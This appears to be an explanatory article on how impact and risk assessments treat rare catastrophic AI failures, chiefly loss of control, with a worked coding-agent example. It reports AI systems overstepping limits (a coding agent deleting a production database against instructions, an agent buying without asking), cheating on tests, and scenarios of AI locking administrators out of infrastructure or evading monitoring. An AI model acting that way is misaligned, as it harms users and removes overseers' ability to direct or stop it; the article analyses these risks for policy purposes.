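# Low-probability catastrophic AI failures in impact assessments and risk assessments

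## What impact assessments and risk assessments record

Organisations use impact assessments and risk assessments to work out what harm a project or system could cause, usually before they commit to it. An impact assessment describes the possible effects on people or the environment. A risk assessment identifies harmful events and estimates their likelihood and severity. Governments have long required one or the other for motorways, nuclear power stations and large stores of personal data, and several now require them for artificial intelligence.

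Both kinds of document work better for common harms than for rare and extreme ones. An author who lists harms may leave out a catastrophe as too far-fetched, or enter it next to a billing error without distinguishing the two. Weighing harms by probability requires an estimate for each, and there may be no estimate that anyone trusts for something that has never happened. In AI policy, the hardest case is loss of control, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

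### Where the two documents come from

The first impact assessments covered environmental effects. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* required U.S. federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" about every major action that would significantly affect the human environment. Under the Act's current text, the responsible official must describe the action's reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, including the unavoidable adverse ones, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. The official must also describe the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The Act does not list the probability of an effect among the required contents. When deciding how thorough a review to carry out, an agency need not do new scientific research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice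 and would not take unreasonable time or money.

The statement informs a decision but doesn't dictate it, so an agency that has properly described a grave harm may still go ahead. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a federal appeals case about reactor licences, repeated the Supreme Court's description of the Act as "purely procedural". Garcia also quoted an older Supreme Court decision on the Act's purpose, which is to keep officials from discovering important effects only "after resources have been committed". Governments and companies later copied the format to assess social effects, human rights and privacy, and the AI versions descend from those assessments.

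Numerical risk assessment came out of engineering, and its founding document is about nuclear reactors. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission was working with Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen planned to use fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed. The analyst starts from the accident, works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and calculates the accident's probability from the failure rates of the parts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they knew how to do it.

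The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission, published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Rasmussen's team put the chance that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. The team acknowledged that the reactor risk was "estimated, rather than measured", since no American commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

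Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes the response to the study in an essay also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. Critics disputed the calculations. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found some of the numbers "indefensible" and said the summary greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC then disowned the summary. About two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators slowly resumed using the technique, and according to Wellock, it was more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe.

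### Harm, severity, probability and foreseeability

Harm is damage to people, property, society or the environment. Its severity is how bad it would be, including how many people it would affect and whether it could be reversed. Its probability is the chance that it happens within some period, usually a year. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, expected harm is the average number of deaths that the estimates imply.

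People use the word "risk" for several of these things, which causes confusion. The entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) separates five common meanings. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be a probability, as in a smoker's risk of about 50% of a shortened life. In many technical fields risk now means expected harm, a usage that entered risk analysis with Rasmussen's study. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" if the chooser knows the probabilities and "under uncertainty" otherwise. So an engineer who calls the risk of a meltdown small may mean that meltdowns are unlikely, or that probability times damage is small, and a listener can accept one claim while doubting the other. The EU's AI Act defines risk in terms of both probability and severity.

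The same entry cautions that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins and similar textbook devices have "known" probabilities. In practice, the important distinction is between probabilities based on a long record, such as the failure rate of a well-documented component, and experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need constant revision.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is the legal test for which possible harms an assessment must cover. The American statute omitted the term for decades. The U.S. Code (2015) required a statement on "the environmental impact of the proposed action", and Congress added the qualifier in 2023. Agencies can interpret it narrowly. The Department of Agriculture's 2026 rules, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), limit "effects" to reasonably foreseeable changes with a reasonably close causal link to the decision. Under these rules, officials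 should generally ignore effects remote in time or place, or at the end of a long causal chain.

An assessment omits any harm that fails such a test, however severe. An official could easily argue that a runaway AI system fails it, because the system would be years and many steps removed from the decision to buy some software. American agencies once had to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information, but the government withdrew that rule in 1986, as the law article *Worst Case Analyses* recounts.

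### Why a document's title proves little

*AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines risk assessments in its glossary as "very similar to impact assessments" but looking specifically at how likely harmful outcomes are. It also warns that people sometimes use the terms interchangeably, and it describes the Canadian government's "algorithmic impact assessment" as a mandatory risk assessment tool.

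The simple contrast between impact assessments and risk assessments does not hold in European data protection law, where an impact assessment is also supposed to judge probability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. Recital 76, which the Weizenbaum-Institut's *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR* reproduces, directs organisations to determine both the likelihood and the severity of the risk to people's rights.

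In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, adopted a standard template for data protection impact assessments and put it out to consultation. The board's guide to the template, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), separates harms by how they arise. One part covers threats that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", such as keeping data for too long. Another covers accidental, unlawful or abnormal events, for which the organisation assesses the risk, plans further safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk. Loss of control would be an abnormal event. The trade outlet PPC Land reported, in *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more*, that under the template a risk may count as unacceptable when its potential severity is very high, even if its likelihood is low.

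Even an environmental impact statement can rely on probabilities. When the NRC renews a reactor's operating licence, it relies on a generic environmental impact statement, which it revised in 2024. The statement rates the environmental impact of severe accidents, those that substantially damage the reactor core, as "small". The NRC accepted that such an accident could have significant consequences, but it weighted them by their probability, which it considered extremely low. Its new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the upper bound it had already called small in 1996, which left ample room for other factors that it expected to raise the risk four- or fivefold.

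Two environmental groups objected that the NRC had paid too little attention to ageing components and climate change. Garcia and the other judges rejected the objections in July 2026, partly because of that margin. Here "small" describes the product of probability and damage, so someone who read only the rating would not learn how bad the accident could be.

A document titled "impact assessment" may use any of three formats. A harm catalogue, which can be all or part of an impact assessment, lists harms without estimating their probability. A risk assessment estimates both probability and severity. In a hybrid format, the author must examine some severe harms specified in advance and judge how likely they are.

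### Degrees of loss of control

Official texts define loss of control differently. The definition given above, about people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, follows the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses a stricter definition, under which the systems must be outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that, read literally, the Code's definition could cover an AI system that cheats on a test, since the user has failed to direct it reliably. The Report's definition would exclude that case.

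To clarify what people mean by the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost for, and plotted each by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). They used economic cost as a proxy for both, and derived three degrees from the plot.

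Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can stop easily and cheaply. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the inflation-adjusted value of $1 billion, the loss at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues give two real examples. A coding system deleted a production database after being told explicitly to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking when the user had only wanted it to find the cheapest option. They do not regard deviation as loss of control proper.

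Bounded loss of control begins above that line and covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, an AI system locks the human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the machines offline, but recovery takes a long time. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction, and includes the other four scenarios. The boundary between bounded and strict is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

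*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, calls the taxonomy approximate. The plot uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so its two scales show a single measurement. It therefore has no proper place for an event that does little damage but cannot be stopped, or for one that is ruinous but brief. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. The degrees are still useful because they distinguish a deleted database from human extinction.

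Bounded and strict loss of control fit badly into any assessment form, partly because they lack a full-scale precedent. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no real event as large as the scenarios they had plotted. Reactor analysts in the 1970s had no meltdown to study either, but they could break a reactor into components and use a growing body of operating data. AI researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let a system cause loss of control, or how strong those capabilities would have to be.

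The harm may also be irreversible. After Three Mile Island, engineers could revisit their estimates and regulators their rules, but strict loss of control might leave nobody to do either. Stix and colleagues warn that the milder, bounded kind can develop gradually, so people may be unable to say when they lost control. Without a clear date, it is hard to assign the event a yearly probability.

Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of any particular scenario, so an assessor who has to record a likelihood gets no figure from them. They nevertheless think it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point, partly because they expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. They also acknowledge the sceptical view that the whole threat is "remote, impalpable, and speculative".

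### An invented example: the coding agent

The following example is hypothetical and uses round figures. A firm deploys an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision, and gives it wide access to the firm's source code, customer database and servers. The firm's assessor identifies three harms.

| Harm | What happens | Severity | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
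| A | The agent writes faulty code that the firm has to repair | €100,000 | 50% |
| B | The agent exposes customer data in a breach | €20 million | 1% |
| C | People lose control of the agent, and it does damage far beyond the firm | €1 trillion | Unknown |

The firm could check the figures for Harm A against its own record of software faults, and those for Harm B against breaches at companies of a similar size. Harm C, at €1 trillion, is far above the $1.4 billion threshold but short of extinction, so it is a bounded loss of control. Most of the damage would fall on people who have no part in the assessment. No firm has a record of such events to count, but the assessor still has to fill in the last column.

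## Listing harms without their likelihood

A harm catalogue has no column for probability, so an assessor could enter Harm C without inventing a number. But most of the AI forms closest to this format either have no place for such a harm or give it so little weight that a reader could miss it.

### What the forms require

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the oldest of these. Federal agencies have had to complete one since a directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the official in charge of a programme to publish the final results before the system goes into production.

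The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Its May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department is doing to reduce the risk. The risk answers earn up to 169 points, of which up to 55 come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about the system's impact, and the other 62 from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The department's score as a percentage of the maximum determines the project's impact level. There are four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Level I means little or no impact, Level II moderate impact, Level III high impact, and Level IV, for scores above 75%, "very high impact".

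Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more thorough peer review and more human involvement in decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from a project's risk score, so a project with 130 points would drop from Level IV to Level III.

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and also ask how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. Officials therefore grade severity, but none of the six areas concerns how likely a harm is.

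Adding up points also limits how much severity can matter. A system with full marks for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact", while one with full marks everywhere except impact would score 69% and reach Level III. No real project would score so unevenly, but an extreme harm cannot determine the result by itself. The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing about a harm lowers the score.

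Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. This requirement applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm likely to affect them. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

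The article doesn't require an estimate of probability or a grade of severity, although the Act defines risk by both. It refers to likelihood only in the word "likely", which determines whether a harm belongs in the document. The article also exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic. The Act puts other duties on the companies that supply those systems, but the exemption means that no rights assessment is required in the setting of Apollo Research's scenario in which an AI system locks out the administrators.

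These duties do not apply yet. The original start date for the high-risk systems that Article 27 covers was 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted this year moved it to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The amendments also include "greater allowances" for the Article 27 assessments, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, is voluntary guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems. It has the widest scope of the four, covering how a system's intended and foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and societies. Organisations set their own scales and thresholds, so two firms could both follow the standard but treat likelihood and severity differently.

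The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect, would have required businesses to assess any AI system they used for important decisions about consumers, once a year and after each substantial modification. They would have had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, data, performance and monitoring, and analyse any "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", including the nature of the discrimination and the steps taken against it. The law specified no other harm for the assessment, and it did not require businesses to estimate the probability of discrimination or grade its severity.

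In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not require impact assessments. Developers must instead tell their business customers about a system's known harmful uses, limitations and risks. Businesses must tell consumers that they use such a system and explain any decision that goes against the consumer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date in late November.

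| Form | Status | Probability asked for? | Severity graded? | Whose harms count? | Could loss of control be entered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | In force | No | Yes, as part of a points total | Mainly people subject to a government decision, but also communities and ecosystems | Only indirectly, as an effect of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 | No, but harms must be "likely" | No | Groups likely to be affected by one use of the system | Only if the organisation thinks it likely to harm those groups |
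| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published 2025, voluntary | Up to the organisation | Up to the organisation | Individuals, groups and societies | Yes, if the organisation considers it foreseeable |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Repealed before it took effect | No | No | Consumers facing discrimination | No |
| Colorado, 2026 law | From 1 January 2027 | No impact assessment | No impact assessment | Consumers, employees and job applicants | No, though a developer might disclose it as a "known" risk |

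### One deployment and the people it affects

The Canadian, European and Colorado forms all start from one organisation's use of one system. This suits a benefits agency checking whether its software treats claimants fairly, because the agency knows who the claimants are and can change the software. It doesn't suit the hypothetical coding agent. Neither Colorado law would cover the coding agent, because it writes software and makes no decisions about individuals. It would also fall outside the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the firm is not a Canadian government department. The firm would have to write an impact assessment only if it chose to follow the ISO standard.

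Suppose a welfare agency used the same agent to decide claims. The agency would have to fill in a form, and the people affected would be the claimants. Most of the damage in Harm C, however, would fall on people who had never dealt with the agency. An assessor could include them by listing everyone as an affected group, but the rest of the form would make little sense for a group that size, since billions of people cannot use a complaints procedure.

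Assessing one deployment at a time also hides risks that add up across deployments. If 10,000 organisations use the agent and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of setting off a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is about 1% a year. Yet each organisation could reasonably leave so remote an event out of its own assessment. The chances would not actually be independent, because all 10,000 organisations would be running the same model. A shared flaw might appear in many places at once, and no single assessor would be responsible for looking for it.

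The legal scholar Noam Kolt made a broader version of this criticism while the AI Act was still a proposal. Kolt argues that American and European proposals largely failed to address "algorithmic black swans", Kolt's term for large-scale harms from AI that are hard to predict. Kolt identifies three gaps: general-purpose systems that many other products depend on, the spread of AI to people who misuse it, and damage to social and political institutions. These harms arise when technology interacts with organisations, culture and regulation, so an assessor who examines only the technology could miss them. The companies that build AI systems bear only part of these harms, so they have little reason to look for them.

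The EU has since adopted separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so Kolt's criticism no longer describes the whole AI Act. It still applies to Article 27, under which an organisation assesses its own use of an AI system.

### Known, likely and foreseeable harms

Each of these texts limits which harms the document must cover, and an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to fit within any of those limits. Colorado's 2024 law covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination, and only to the extent that the information was reasonably available to the business. The 2026 law requires developers to disclose only "known" risks. A lawyer might argue that loss of control is a known risk because researchers have published so much about it. A developer could answer that nobody knows it to be a risk of the developer's own product.

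Under Article 27, organisations must take account of the information the system's supplier gives them. A hospital or a bank is unlikely to find out on its own that a model might evade human control, so if the supplier doesn't mention the possibility, the assessor will probably leave it out. American environmental law has a long history of argument over the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" and over severe accidents, but that case law does not necessarily apply to an AI assessment form that uses the same phrase.

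General-purpose AI makes the difficulty worse, because the user may not know what the system can do. The policy writer Dean Ball makes this point in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, using Colorado's 2024 law as the example. Ball grants that an impact assessment can make sense for a narrow system. Software that a bank trains on its old loan records may reproduce past discrimination, and checking for this costs relatively little compared with the large investment the bank is already making.

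Ball then imagines a dentist trying out a new general-purpose model for help with invoices and paperwork. Within a minute the model has automated the paperwork, written thousands of lines of code, built a statistical model of patients' future dental needs and proposed new prices. Since the prices could affect protected groups, the dentist probably needs an impact assessment, which has to begin with the model's purpose and intended uses. But the dentist has "very little idea what this system can do" and cannot get practical experience with it until the assessment is finished.

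Ball worries that such laws would discourage businesses from adopting AI. His argument also applies to catastrophic risks, though the essay is not about them. A dentist who cannot list the ordinary uses of a model has even less chance of listing the ways people might lose control of it. One reader commented that changing a business so heavily without understanding the system would be irresponsible, and that having no required checks also seemed bad. The objection is fair, but the dentist is still the wrong person to check for catastrophic risks, whereas the model's developer can run tests and study the training process.

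Ball wanted legislators to exempt generative AI foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, from these laws. Colorado's 2026 law partly does this by excluding tools that talk to consumers in ordinary language, if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions about people and a usage policy forbids such use. The exclusion does not make developers responsible for considering catastrophic risks. Developers covered by the law must pass on known risks but have no duty under it to investigate unknown ones.

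### When every harm gets the same space

Suppose Harm C passes all these tests and the firm with the coding agent writes a simple harm catalogue. It might look like this.

| Harm | Who is affected | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A: The agent writes faulty code | The firm | A programmer reviews the agent's changes |
| B: The agent exposes customer data | Customers | The agent needs permission to open the customer database |
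| C: People lose control of the agent | People far beyond the firm | Staff can cut off the agent's access |

All three entries are true, and each has one line in the table. But by the example's figures, Harm C would cost 50,000 times as much as Harm B and ten million times as much as Harm A. Harm A has a 50% chance of happening in any year, while nobody knows the probability of Harm C. One manager reading the table could mistake loss of control for another technical problem with a technical fix. Another could assume that the assessor considers it as likely as a software bug, and dismiss the whole document as alarmist.

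The last column is misleading in a different way, because it records only whether a safeguard exists and so gives all three harms the same tick. Programmers can catch most faulty code by reviewing it, and the firm can test whether they do. Cutting off the agent's access is a much weaker safeguard against Harm C, because staff who have lost control of the agent may no longer be able to do it.

A severity column would help, and Canada's form shows that officials can grade severity without estimating probability. But the grades would have to extend far enough to distinguish large harms from catastrophic ones. On a four-point scale, the firm might rate a €20 million breach "high" and a €1 trillion disaster "very high", which would put them only one step apart.

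### Reasons for leaving probability out

The people who design harm catalogues leave out probability deliberately, partly for a moral reason. If a government wrongly denies someone a benefit because of their race, it has wronged that person, even if the software makes this mistake only once in 10,000 cases. On this view, an assessor who multiplies the violation by a small probability treats the person's rights as something the government may trade for convenience.

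The argument is strong for discrimination by a system that handles thousands of cases, because even a small error rate will almost certainly harm some people. A one-off catastrophe such as loss of control is different. It would violate the rights of huge numbers of people, perhaps including the right to life, but most likely it would happen to all of them or to none. An assessor who ignores the odds cannot tell a serious warning from a far-fetched story. Someone could invent a chain of events in which a spell-checker ends civilisation, but nobody thinks offices should plan for it.

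The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, offer a more practical version of the moral argument. Under them, a company that cannot address all its human rights impacts at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. In the UN's guide to the principles, severity is the main factor in deciding what to address first, but probability can play some role.

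Strict loss of control would rank at or near the top on all three measures, so a company that ranked its harms this way would have to deal with it before the software bugs. That is an advantage over a plain list. But the ranking covers only harms that the company has already identified as connected with its business, and identifying them involves a judgement about likelihood, even if the company calls it a judgement about what is "foreseeable" or "plausible". The official forms also don't apply the UN's ranking. Article 27 requires no ranking, and Canada adds severity to points for other things.

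Estimates may also be dishonest, because a company that wants to launch a product has an interest in a low one. If the coding firm wrote "one in a billion" next to Harm C, a regulator would have no data to refute it. The number might also look more scientific than an admission of ignorance, much as the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* conveyed more certainty than the analysis behind it.

For loss of control, this seems the best of the three reasons. But removing the probability column doesn't remove the company's discretion. An assessor who can't enter a low probability can still decide that the harm is unforeseeable and leave it out. Outsiders will find that harder to challenge, because a regulator who reads "one in a billion" can ask where the figure came from, but may not realise that anyone considered Harm C if it isn't on the form.

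### Who decides what counts as an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, compares AI assessments with older ones for the environment, human rights, privacy and public finances. It distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors measure. For example, an environmental assessment might measure a pollutant in a river, while the harm is that people fall ill or can no longer eat what they grow. Someone has to choose which measurement will stand in for the harm.

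They argue that an assessment holds an organisation to account only if it goes to a "forum", a body that can judge it and require changes. In many environmental assessments, a government agency is the forum. In a human rights assessment, the company often commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on. Government agencies typically judge their own privacy assessments. The danger for AI is that organisations will settle on impacts that are easy for them to measure but poorly reflect the harms people suffer.

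Loss of control is an extreme case of both problems. The harm has not happened, so an assessor can only measure something that might lead to it, such as whether a model tries to escape monitoring in a test. It is uncertain how well such a test tracks the real danger. The coding firm also has no outside forum for Harm C. Its managers decide whether to list the harm, whether the safeguard is good enough and whether to go ahead, while most of the people at risk do not know about the decision.

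Metcalf and colleagues recommend involving affected communities and several kinds of expert. For a hiring system, an organisation can find job applicants and ask them. It is less clear who should speak for everyone threatened by a loss of control, especially if that includes people not yet born. The demand for an outside forum is easier to apply to this risk, because a regulator with technical staff could review the company's judgement without consulting the whole population.

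### Adding catastrophe to the form

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides draft instructions for correcting some of the format's omissions while keeping the format. The instructions are intended for both impact assessments and risk assessments, as part of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing at the time.

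Most directly, they say that assessors should look for scenarios with severe consequences for society and not concentrate only on the most likely ones. Assessors also shouldn't ignore a scenario because they cannot yet measure its probability or size, especially if the results could be catastrophic. They can enter it in a risk register, a running list of identified risks, and return to it later. The firm in the example could then record Harm C as "probability unknown" instead of dropping it.

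Barrett and colleagues also have assessors consider damage to critical infrastructure, the economy, national security, democratic institutions and the environment, as well as harm to the organisation and to individuals. Assessors ask whether their answers would change over a period longer than the next year, and name in advance the events that should lead them to reassess, such as the arrival of much more powerful AI systems. For the coding firm, one such event would obviously be a new version of the underlying model. Barrett and colleagues include correlated failures, in which AI systems fail together across several essential services, among the warning signs of catastrophe. This partly addresses the problem of 10,000 separate assessments, but only if each assessor knows how widely others use the same model.

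The guidance tells assessors to include extreme events without precedent, but it still describes its subject as "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, and a cautious lawyer could cite that phrase to leave those events out. The guidance also suggests that organisations will benefit from considering harm to society, because a disaster could damage their reputation, reduce their sales or expose them to lawsuits. This is true only up to a point, because the coding firm cannot lose more than it owns and its own interests give it no reason to worry about losses beyond that amount. In a €1 trillion disaster, almost the whole loss would fall on others.

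The severity scale also has a ceiling. Barrett and colleagues adapted it from a NIST guide to information security. A "high" impact is a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, on individuals or on society, and a major financial loss can be enough. A "very high" impact means several such effects. The €20 million data breach might well count as "high" for the coding firm, while Harm C and human extinction would both be "very high". The guidance lets organisations use numerical estimates of consequences instead, which would distinguish all three harms.

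Even a scale without a ceiling would not settle how much the firm should spend on preventing Harm C compared with Harm B. Kolt proposes that policymakers who compare the costs and benefits of AI rules should give worst-case outcomes greater weight. To do that, they must first decide how much weight the worst case would otherwise receive, which depends on its probability.

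## Weighing harms by probability

Kolt wants policymakers to give worst cases extra weight, which presupposes that harms already have an ordinary weight. In a risk assessment, that weight is the harm's probability. It lets an assessor compare Harm C with a software bug, which a harm catalogue does not. But the comparison is only as reliable as the probability estimate, and for a rare catastrophe, different estimates can make the weighted harm negligible or overwhelming.

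### Risk as a table

Two American risk analysts gave the definition that much of the field still uses. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

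R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

They call the same table without the probabilities a "hazard". The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. In their terms, a harm catalogue that lists severity but not probability describes hazards.

Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of confidence. They distinguish it from frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials. To give the scale a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Your confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower is 0.632, and if you are exactly as confident that a horse will win tomorrow, your probability for the horse is also 0.632. So they don't accept a shortage of data as a reason to leave the column blank, because in that situation "there is nothing else one can do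 but use probability". On this view, the coding firm should replace "Unknown" with an estimate, even if it is a very wide range.

The EU's AI Act uses two of the three parts. Article 3(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a project description from KASTEL, a security research institute in Karlsruhe, points to another difficulty: the definition implies numbers, while much of the Act concerns risks to fundamental rights, which people usually judge in words.

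### The coding agent's expected harm

The most common way to combine a harm's probability and severity is to multiply them. For the coding agent, this gives an expected harm for each row of the table. Nobody knows the probability of Harm C, so the table uses three possible values.

| Harm | Severity | Probability per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Faulty code | €100,000 | 50% | €50,000 |
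| B: Data breach | €20 million | 1% | €200,000 |
| C: Loss of control, low guess | €1 trillion | One in a billion | €1,000 |
| C: Loss of control, middle guess | €1 trillion | One in a million | €1 million |
| C: Loss of control, high guess | €1 trillion | One in 10,000 | €100 million |

Harm C ranks last with the low guess, at less than 1% of the total, and first with the high guess, at more than 99%. The firm's other estimates could be wrong by half without changing much, but the ranking of Harm C depends almost entirely on a probability for which the firm has no evidence. Harm C overtakes the faulty code at a probability of one in 20 million a year and the data breach at one in five million.

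### What the product hides

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula that risk is probability "times" consequence, because multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same risk as a frequent nuisance. They prefer to define risk as probability "and" consequence.

Suppose the chance of Harm C is exactly one in five million a year, so that its expected harm is €200,000, the same as for the data breach. Among 1,000 similar firms there would be about ten breaches a year, and an insurer could pay for all of them by charging each firm a little over €200,000, so the expected harm is close to what each firm would actually pay. Harm C would cost nothing in almost every year, but €1 trillion in the year it happened, which no insurer could cover. The expected harm also omits who bears the loss and whether anyone can undo it. A reader who sees only "€200,000" can't tell the two harms apart,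 just as readers of the NRC's "small" rating couldn't tell how bad a reactor accident would be.

Kaplan and Garrick propose representing risk as a curve instead because, they write, a single number "is not a big enough concept" for it. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level, adds up the probability of all the scenarios at least that bad. For the coding agent, the chance of losing at least €100,000 in a year is about 51%, the chance of losing at least €20 million is about 1%, and the chance of losing €1 trillion is the probability the assessor assigns to Harm C.

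When the probabilities are themselves in doubt, they draw a family of curves instead of one, each with its own level of confidence. The coding firm could draw three, one for each guess. The curves would nearly coincide up to €20 million and then separate, and at €1 trillion the highest would be 100,000 times the lowest. Unlike a single total, the curves would show a manager that the firm understands its data breaches but not Harm C.

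The table can include a row for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had complained that no list of accidents is complete. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a category called "other", for which the analyst must also give a probability. The analyst always has one piece of evidence for this estimate, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would have its own row. That evidence is much stronger after decades of running similar machines than it is for a newly released AI agent.

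### Rounding a catastrophe to zero

Most firms fill in a form rather than draw curves. If the form records percentages to one decimal place, all three guesses for Harm C would round to 0.0%, and multiplying that by €1 trillion would give an expected harm of zero. With the high guess, this rounding would leave out €100 million a year of expected harm, 500 times as much as the data breach.

Some analysts deliberately ignore events below a probability cut-off, because nobody can study every conceivable accident. The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a discussion draft, gives the example of a building code that covers every earthquake with at least a 1% chance of happening each year and disregards rarer ones. To check whether the cut-off is safe, Nordhaus suggests lowering it to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on, and seeing whether the rule about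 building near the fault changes. Often it barely does, because the rarer earthquakes are worse but not by enough to matter.

The coding agent can fail this check. With a cut-off of 1%, the firm would keep Harms A and B and spend its money on preventing breaches, but it might have to put loss of control first if the cut-off were one in a million. A cut-off based only on probability is safe when severity varies little, and here one harm is 50,000 times as large as the next largest.

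The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. Suppose the firm ignores anything below one in ten million a year, and its assessor splits Harm C into 100 routes to disaster, each with a chance of one in 100 million. The firm would then ignore every route, although their combined chance is one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recounts that the American authorities once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit has to be lower when it covers a narrower scenario or a shorter time, which is why aviation's limits per flight-hour look so much stricter than limits per year.

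### When severity has no ceiling

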